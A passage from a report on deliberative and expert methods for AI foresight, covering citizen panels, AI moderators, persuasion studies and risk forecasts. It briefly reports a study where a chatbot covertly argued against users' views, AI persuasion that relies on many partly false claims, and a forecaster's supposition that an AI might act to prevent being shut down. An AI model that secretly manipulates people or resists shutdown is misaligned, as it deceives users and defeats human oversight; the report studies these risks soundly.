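To work out what a government should do, participants have to compare its options across the scenarios. For the oilseed rape, the group lists the decisions open to the government, such as a full licence, a five-year licence or a refusal, and asks how each would turn out in each scenario. A five-year licence could be wise if weeds become resistant, but pointless if hardly anyone wants the crop. During deliberation, participants learn about these combinations, question specialists, hear one another's reasons and then judge the options.

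### A Danish consensus conference, step by step

The Danish consensus conference gives lay participants an unusual amount of control over this work. An oversight committee of experts and stakeholders first guides the writing of the background material. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, the organisers then recruit 12 to 15 citizens and pay them a stipend. One panel that Hendriks describes included an artist, a stockbroker, an engineer, a tarot reader and a furniture maker.

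The panel receives an information pack and meets for two preparatory weekends, where a facilitator helps its members learn the basics and write the questions for the conference. For the oilseed rape, they might ask who pays if pollen contaminates an organic farm, a question a toxicologist would have no reason to raise. They also help choose the experts who will answer. Process Arts' *Consensus Conference*, a guide for organisers, recommends a selection that reveals professional disagreements.

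The conference lasts two to four days. Experts answer the panel's questions, the panel asks follow-up questions, and the audience can ask questions too. According to Involve's *Consensus conference*, the press and public can attend, which makes it harder for an expert to give the panel and a minister different answers. The panel then deliberates, writes its report and presents it. Perko (2025) notes in *The Danish Consensus Conference* that the consensus should not come from a majority vote or negotiation, so members have to persuade one another.

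Health Canada estimates that the whole process takes at least three to four months. The Danish organisers tried to start early enough for the report to reach members of parliament before they debated the subject.

The format has failed in some respects. Health Canada cites an evaluation of a Danish panel, which found that the panel had not dealt properly with concerns that cut across several topics and could not make up for public interest advocates who were too timid. Panellists in Calgary, Canada, complained that their recommendations had been distorted. The panel is also so small that a random draw would leave out the spray workers about three times in four.

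### Citizens' assemblies, Deliberative Polls and ECAST

Citizens' assemblies are larger, typically with 50 to 200 people, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Members are selected by lottery, hear evidence and then deliberate in small facilitated groups. Organisers often plan the seating so that each table has a mix of attitudes and backgrounds.

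Assemblies usually vote on recommendations instead of writing one agreed statement. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that many send policymakers only the recommendations that more than 75 per cent of members support. In an assembly of 100, a recommendation could therefore go forward with 24 members against it, while policymakers would not receive one with 70 in favour, although a minister might well want to know about it. For plural foresight, the organiser should publish every vote, including those on failed proposals, with the reasons on both sides.

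Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, measures participants' private opinions before and after deliberation without asking them to agree. A random sample answers a survey, reads a balanced briefing, talks in small groups with neutral moderators, questions experts, and then answers the survey again. Reporting the distribution of private opinions protects dissenters, but the survey doesn't record people's reasons, so the organisers also need records of the discussions.

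The American network Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST) puts more work into choosing the question. By 2021 it had held 40 deliberations with about 2,100 people, for clients including NASA. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) describes the three phases of ECAST's process, which together take 18 months to three years.

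1. **Problem framing.** Focus groups of 15 to 20 citizens discuss their hopes and concerns with very little background material, then respond to information about the technology. A workshop of experts and stakeholders considers what the citizens said and helps to design the main event. The team tries out the design on a small group.
2. **Deliberation.** About 80 to 100 people, who received an information pack two weeks earlier, meet for a day at tables of six to eight. In each session they watch a short video, talk with a neutral facilitator, complete a group activity and fill in individual worksheets.
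3. **Results and integration.** The team analyses the votes, written reasons and observers' notes. It takes early results to a second workshop of experts and stakeholders, who suggest what to analyse next.

| Format | Participants | Who shapes the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 12–15 | The panel, within a topic that the organiser chose | One agreed report |
| Citizens' assembly | 50–200 | Usually the body that commissions it | Recommendations, often with a high voting threshold |
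| Deliberative Poll | Often a few hundred, in small groups | The organisers | Private opinions before and after |
| ECAST | 80–100 at each site | Citizens' focus groups, then experts and stakeholders | Ratings, votes and written reasons |

### Who sets the question, writes the briefing and picks the witnesses

The question a panel is given can determine its conclusion, even when the panel reasons carefully. If a panel is asked whether farmers should be allowed to grow a particular oilseed rape, it can only choose between yes and no. Asking how farmers should control weeds lets it also consider crop rotation, mechanical weeding and other seeds. ECAST's focus groups start from the broader kind of question. In a project on driverless cars, participants first discussed transport in general, so the team learned which transport problems they cared about before anyone presented driverless cars as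 the solution.

The briefing comes next. In some past consensus conferences, a journalist compiled it, and experts and commentators reviewed it. newDemocracy's *Consensus Conferences* says that these reviewers could add material but not veto any. This rule is sensible because a reviewer with a veto could remove the best argument against their own position. ECAST invites people with openly opposed views to its design workshop rather than looking for neutral reviewers, and its briefing includes cards that summarise the positions of various experts, stakeholders and members of the public.

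Kaplan and colleagues accept that any briefing will influence people. They compare the results with what the unbriefed focus groups said, and have observers note how participants use the material. This comparison is useful, but it cannot isolate the briefing's effect because the focus groups had different participants and a different format. A better test would be to give half the tables, chosen at random, a briefing by a different writer.

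Witnesses can frame a subject too. A lay panel can choose only among the experts it has heard of, so the organiser's first list matters even when the panel has the final say. If that list for the oilseed rape contains six plant scientists and no weed contractor, the panel may never learn that it needs one. ECAST has let experts answer participants' questions only through an intermediary, which limits the influence of a charming witness but makes cross-examination harder.

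ECAST also tries to limit the number of participants who work in the field or campaign about it, reasoning that they have already made their views known through lobbying and public hearings and tend to dominate discussions. This makes sense for a seed company's scientist, but a strict rule would also exclude spray workers, who work with the product and have no lobbyists.

### Group polarisation

Some critics doubt that discussion improves judgement even when the briefing is fair. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when like-minded people deliberate, they tend to adopt a more extreme version of their original view. He called this group polarisation and gave two main explanations, neither of which depends on whether the original view is right. A group that leans against the licence will think of more arguments against it than for it, so its members mostly hear further reasons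 to oppose it. Members also want the group's approval, so they move towards the position it seems to admire.

The objection is serious for the separate meetings that help marginalised groups to speak freely. It does not apply in the same way to mixed panels with a moderator and a balanced briefing. The evidence on deliberation in general is divided. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers, about half of which found that deliberation increased polarisation and half that it reduced it.

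Goyal and colleagues analysed two online Deliberative Polls run with the technology company Meta. One had 6,342 respondents and was about virtual worlds, and the other had 1,529 and was about generative AI. The organisers randomly assigned some people to deliberate and others only to answer the two surveys. Opinions in the survey-only group moved closer together, while opinions in the deliberating group moved closer on some questions and further apart on others. People with extreme views softened them slightly more if they had deliberated.

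The researchers also measured whether people changed places. Suppose three participants rate the licence 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 before they deliberate. If their ratings afterwards are 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but stayed in the same order. If the ratings are 6, 5 and 8, the person who started at 2 has overtaken the person who started at 5. Kendall's tau captures this difference by comparing every pair of people:

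tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for the ratings 4, 5 and 6, and (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33 for the ratings 6, 5 and 8. It was lower among people who deliberated than in the survey-only group on 97 per cent of the questions in the larger poll and 93 per cent in the smaller one.

Participants changed places relative to one another, which suggests that group polarisation does not describe balanced panels well. If everyone had moved further in the direction they already leaned, their order would have stayed much the same. The results do not show that the new opinions were better, because participants who became confused would also have changed places.

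Data from a third event, with 617 people in 116 groups, support part of Sunstein's explanation. The more support participants voiced for a proposal, the more their group moved towards it. Even people who had not spoken on the subject tended to move. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views well. There was no control group, so the arguments may not have caused the shift, but the result is a good reason to seat people with different opinions at every table.

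Another easy precaution is to have participants rate the options privately before and after the discussion, and to publish both sets of ratings. If a divided group becomes unanimous, readers will see the change, and the observers' notes may help them understand why it happened.

### Multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping gives private ratings more structure, because participants score the options on criteria that they choose and weight themselves. Everyone considers the same basic options but may add others. Participants explain their scores, and usually give a low score for pessimistic assumptions and a high one for optimistic assumptions. Each person's weights add up to 1, and the value of an option is the sum of its weighted scores:

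value = sum of (weight × score)

Suppose a company has built a powerful AI system and a panel is comparing two ways to release it. In a staged release, a few testers get the system first, and access widens only if nothing goes wrong. In an immediate release, everyone gets it at once. An engineer and a nurse on the panel use the same criteria and agree on every score, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), but they weight the criteria differently. All the numbers are invented.

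| Criterion | Staged release | Immediate release | Engineer's weight | Nurse's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid catastrophe | 80 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Access to benefits | 40 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fair distribution of harm | 50 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the engineer, staged release is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 65, and immediate release is worth 30 + 27 + 3 = 60. For the nurse, staged release is worth 24 + 24 + 5 = 53, and immediate release is worth 15 + 54 + 3 = 72. They agree on the facts but weight the criteria differently, so they rank the options in opposite orders.

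The method also shows how far the weights would have to move to change a ranking. If the weight on fairness stays at 0.1 and the weight on catastrophe is w, the weight on access is 0.9 − w. Staged release then leads by

30w − 50(0.9 − w) + 2 = 80w − 43

This is positive only when w is above about 0.54. Anyone who gives catastrophe less weight than that will prefer immediate release.

Averaging would hide the disagreement. The average weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which give staged release a score of 59 and immediate release a score of 66. A report with only these figures would recommend immediate release.

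The scores may be uncertain. Suppose nobody knows how quickly a staged release would widen, so its access score could be anywhere from 20 to 60. For the engineer, staged release is then worth between 59 and 71, compared with 60 for immediate release, and the ranking reverses if the access score falls below about 23. For the nurse, staged release is worth between 41 and 65, which is always less than the 72 for immediate release. Research into how quickly access would widen could therefore change the engineer's mind but not the nurse's, so it might not settle their disagreement.

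When catastrophe is one of the criteria, adding up weighted scores allows a high enough score for access to offset any amount of danger. Participants who reject that trade-off can rule an option out on principle before scoring it, and the report should list such refusals separately. The weights also mean little until the panel has agreed what the scores represent. A weight of 0.6 on catastrophe looks excessive if scores of 80 and 50 represent chances of one and two in a million, but it may be too low if they represent chances of 1 and 10 per cent. Lay participants will need specialists' help with such figures. Deliberative mapping, a related method, has citizens and specialists appraise the same options.

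### AI moderators and summaries

Good facilitators are expensive, so organisers have begun to use software for some of the work. The best-tested example is Stanford's online platform for small video discussions. It keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn (to 45 seconds in the polls Goyal and colleagues studied), sends quiet people private prompts to speak and keeps the group to its agenda. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

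In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. This suggests that software can manage turns without distorting the outcome much, although people may not have understood the subject equally well in each setting. Gelauff and colleagues, who helped build the platform, acknowledge that they could not reproduce the friendships people form over coffee and meals. The platform can also suggest arguments that a group has barely discussed, so whoever supplies those arguments helps frame the debate.

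AI can also help people prepare for group discussions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a disputed policy by text. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

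Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, with more developed reasons. About 62 per cent of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. Opinions changed by about the same total amount in all three conditions, so there was no sign that the chatbot pushed people further than ordinary discussion did. Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video. However, the language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, and its scores may have been biased towards a style of argument that the chatbot had encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against a second AI model and had people check 108 messages, which makes such bias less likely but does not rule it out.

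Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements on a group's behalf. One language model drafts statements from the participants' opinions, and another predicts how far each person will endorse them. The participants criticise a draft, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study with 5,734 UK residents, most of whom preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56 per cent. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

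Volpe objects that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. It can in plural foresight, because the system searches for wording that most people will accept, while the team wants to know where people disagree. The Habermas Machine includes minority criticisms in its revised statements, but a team that uses it should still publish the original opinions next to the final text. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes the agreement itself.

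Summaries pose a similar problem on a larger scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised public opinions, scoring how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. People who thought their view differed from most Americans' got lower scores. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. These gaps are small, and the scores came from another AI model whose ratings agreed only moderately with people's. But they consistently disadvantaged people with minority views, so a team should let participants correct the summary and should quote unusual views in full.

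*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests questions to ask about such tools, including whether a moderator is harsher on certain ideas and whether a translator serves some groups worse than others. The organiser also needs to know who will refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which people, particularly those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI. Using AI to facilitate a panel on the risks of advanced AI could therefore deter many sceptics from joining.

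### When the AI can persuade

An AI system that explains the subject to participants may also change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. On a 100-point scale, the AI shifted people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

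The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

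Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is little help to the organiser of a panel, because members may vote on the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the second major study of 2026, looks more reassuring at first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had changed support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect on that question. A single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21 points.

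Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the people it was meant to persuade, and four in ten of those people never encountered the subject. In an assembly, the organiser makes sure that everybody discusses the subject, and a smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid people to talk about social media with a chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those people's attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion on attitudes to basic income. More than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

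The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that some models were more persuasive than others. A panel on advanced AI also has a conflict of interest if it uses a model from a company whose products it is assessing.

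Organisers can use AI to manage the speaking queue with little concern that it will sway the panel. If they want it to answer questions about the subject, they should treat it as a witness. The panel would question the AI in a shared session, someone with relevant expertise would check the answers, and the organisers would publish the AI's instructions with the transcript. Short answers would help limit its persuasiveness, but the AI that tied with the coached debaters already wrote short answers, so the panel should also hear from a human witness who disagrees with it.

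## Obtaining expert assessments of advanced AI

A specialist witness can explain to a panel how an AI system might help someone attack a power grid, but the panel also needs an expert assessment of how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do. For advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors, researchers cannot estimate these figures from past cases because the worst harms have not happened. They have to ask people for their judgement instead, and the answers vary widely depending on whom they ask and how they define the harm.

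Assessments of advanced AI usually come from domain experts or superforecasters. Domain experts know the technology or its dangers, but most have no verifiable forecasting record. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mainly about politics and economics, but may know little about AI.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They assessed 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, in three rounds between September and November 2025. 214 people completed all three rounds.

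The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
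|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

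Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points. The probability of catastrophe is 15 per cent, and the mean severity is

0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15

The mean is a poor guide on its own. An expert who is certain of substantial harm gets a mean of 3, and so does one who sees an even chance of negligible harm and catastrophe. A panel deciding how cautious to be would want to know which of these views an expert holds.

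The experts went through the scale twice. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were these:

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
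|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10 per cent, but none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. The description of these mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another an international treaty. The drop in the estimates is therefore a rough sign that the experts think the risks can be reduced, but it does not show which policy would reduce them.

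### What the 10 per cent means

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". If forecasts are calibrated, about one in ten events given a 10 per cent chance will happen. Nobody knows whether this panel's forecasts are calibrated. The researchers also use 10 per cent as a reference line for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9 to 18.1 per cent, so a similar panel could easily have put that risk below the line.

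The definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, "authoritarian lock-in" or a global loss of privacy. An expert on fraud might choose the top level because losses of $20 billion a year reach $100 billion in five years, while an expert on weapons might choose it with a pandemic in mind. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is above the range for "severe" but below the threshold for "catastrophic".

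Some experts were also unsure what to compare the harm with. One described a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. Dozens or hundreds might die each year as a result, but some of them would have missed out anyway if the only alternative was an expensive blood test. An expert's answer can change by a whole level depending on whether they count all of these deaths or only the extra ones.

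Combining the 18 figures into an overall chance of disaster would be wrong because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps to design a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one event could be counted twice. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. If the catastrophes all happened together or not at all, that probability would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 21 per cent. The researchers did not ask for a joint probability, so a team that needs one would have to ask the experts for it separately.

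The way the experts were selected may have raised the ratings. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and these experts rated the dangers they had chosen to work on. When all the experts chose their three main concerns from the full list, the order changed. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

The panel was also narrow geographically. Of the 211 experts in the regional breakdown, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe. Three (1.4 per cent) were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two (0.9 per cent) were in Africa. Since each expert rated only some of the risks, several risks may have received no rating from anyone in Africa. Adding more experts from North America or Europe would make the average rating more stable but would not fill this gap.

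The same experts considered AI users and the people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable to the risks, and put most of the responsibility for addressing those risks on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues observe that disagreement is largely factual when it concerns vulnerability and largely about values when it concerns responsibility, so a team reading such a study should treat the two separately.

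In the later rounds, the experts could read one another's original comments beneath an AI-generated summary. This feature is worth copying because it let them check whether the summary had oversimplified an argument. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which needs more care. It saved time but made leaving the answers unchanged the easiest option, so stable answers in the last round are weak evidence that the experts had reconsidered their views and still held them.

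### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, had tested whether argument could bring the forecasts of experts and superforecasters closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, exchanged written reasons and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

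In 2022, the organisers could not check the accuracy of forecasts about 2100, so they also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, encourages people to understand views they do not share. However, it measures how well participants predict other people's forecasts, which indicates accuracy only if those forecasts are roughly right.

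Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the participants who specialised in AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
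| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups' figures for 2030 are much lower than the Delphi study's, but the tournament asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study counted about one million deaths as a catastrophe. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the tournament's are medians. A minister who saw "0.35 per cent" in one briefing and "21.5 per cent" in another might think the experts had changed their minds, when they had mostly answered different questions.

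Participants disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and about what it could do. Sceptics argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by pursuing them. Others answered that a system might act to prevent humans from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people need to survive, and that it would need to succeed only once.

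A survey after the tournament helps to separate these two disagreements. Among those who replied, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 2 per cent for the experts and 0.225 per cent for the superforecasters. When the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the medians rose to 6 per cent and 1 per cent. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different views of what happens after such AI arrives, although the follow-up question defined extinction less precisely.

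*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) concludes that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and more so when no result would come soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

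The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants described slow written exchanges with teammates they knew mostly as anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject before it came. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements. The experts who finished may also have been unusual, since 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives extinction risks high priority.

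In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most, rather than trying to agree on a number. A foresight team can ask its own experts for such questions, and would then know which events to watch for even if the experts never agree.

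Disagreement about probability also affected priorities less than one might expect. When asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, presumably because they believed extra money would do more good where less had been spent so far.

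### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

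The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this result and three standard tests of AI systems, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

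On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. A team might therefore ask experts how accurate their past predictions about their own field were, and whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate the pace of change.

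Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both rules are easy to calculate, so a team can put their results next to the experts' forecasts as a baseline. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

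Short-range accuracy has not so far shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. Participants who did well on the 38 questions were as worried about 2100 as those who did badly. Those who were good at predicting other people's forecasts were less worried. In the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among AI experts. But that group included only five AI experts, and superforecasters scored better than experts because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may already have known one another's opinions. Neither measure is strong enough evidence to justify discarding either group's estimates.

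### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey goes out of date quickly in this field, so the institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month it asks scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters new questions about AI, and compares their answers with the public's. Many of the questions can be checked within a few years, so the institute should gradually learn which panel members are accurate.

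The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the survey of November and December 2025. One question concerned the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 per cent.

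That is a very large error, but the test was small. A reader pointed out that 33 per cent meant five problems out of 15. Earlier systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones, so the new model added only two to the problems that some AI could solve. The score therefore exaggerates the advance in AI as a whole. Still, the error was in the same direction as in the tournament, and a team that uses expert forecasts of AI capabilities should plan for the possibility that progress will be faster than forecast. The superforecasters also disagreed a good deal around the median, and a quarter of them expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030.

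The groups' forecasts were much closer on questions about the economy around AI. The experts expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the superforecasters 86 and the public 83, compared with 36 in 2024. The groups also forecast when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median member of the public gave this an even chance by the end of 2031, the median expert by 2032 and the median superforecaster by 2033. When experts and superforecasters differ, the experts usually predict more progress.

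Similar forecasts can rest on opposite reasons. Some panellists thought that high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring anyone. A team that collected only the numbers would miss this disagreement, which affects what a government should prepare for.

### Public forecasts

The public was less accurate than specialists overall, despite the close match on data centres. On the tournament's resolved questions, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that score falls in roughly the bottom 3 per cent of participants. A team that wants a probability for a technical event therefore has good reason not to rely on the public for it.

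For very unlikely events, the public's answers can depend almost entirely on the form of the question. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it would be weaker among experts, who had mostly formed an opinion already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be large. If answering in odds lowered the experts' estimate only tenfold, it would fall from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, below the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. A team can test for this effect by asking half of its experts for odds and half for percentages.

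### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI advances

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy combines a guess about the technology with a guess about its consequences. Suppose two economists both expect annual growth of 2.5 per cent, and both think it would be 2 per cent without rapid progress in AI. One thinks rapid progress has a 25 per cent chance of happening and would raise growth to 4 per cent. The other gives it only a 10 per cent chance but thinks it would raise growth to 7 per cent.

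0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5

0.10 × 7 + 0.90 × 2 = 2.5

They seem to agree, but if rapid progress arrived, one would forecast growth of 4 per cent and the other 7 per cent, and they would probably give a finance minister very different advice.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) used this approach with five groups: economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. Respondents read three short scenarios describing what AI might be able to do by 2030. They estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast the US economy both overall and assuming each scenario came true. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people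 at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios covered only AI's capabilities, so respondents had to judge for themselves how much regulation or habit would delay its use.

The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. Yet the average economist thought at least moderate progress in AI was more likely than not, giving the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4 per cent. For the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5 per cent. They also expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth. These would be large changes, but each has some precedent in American history.

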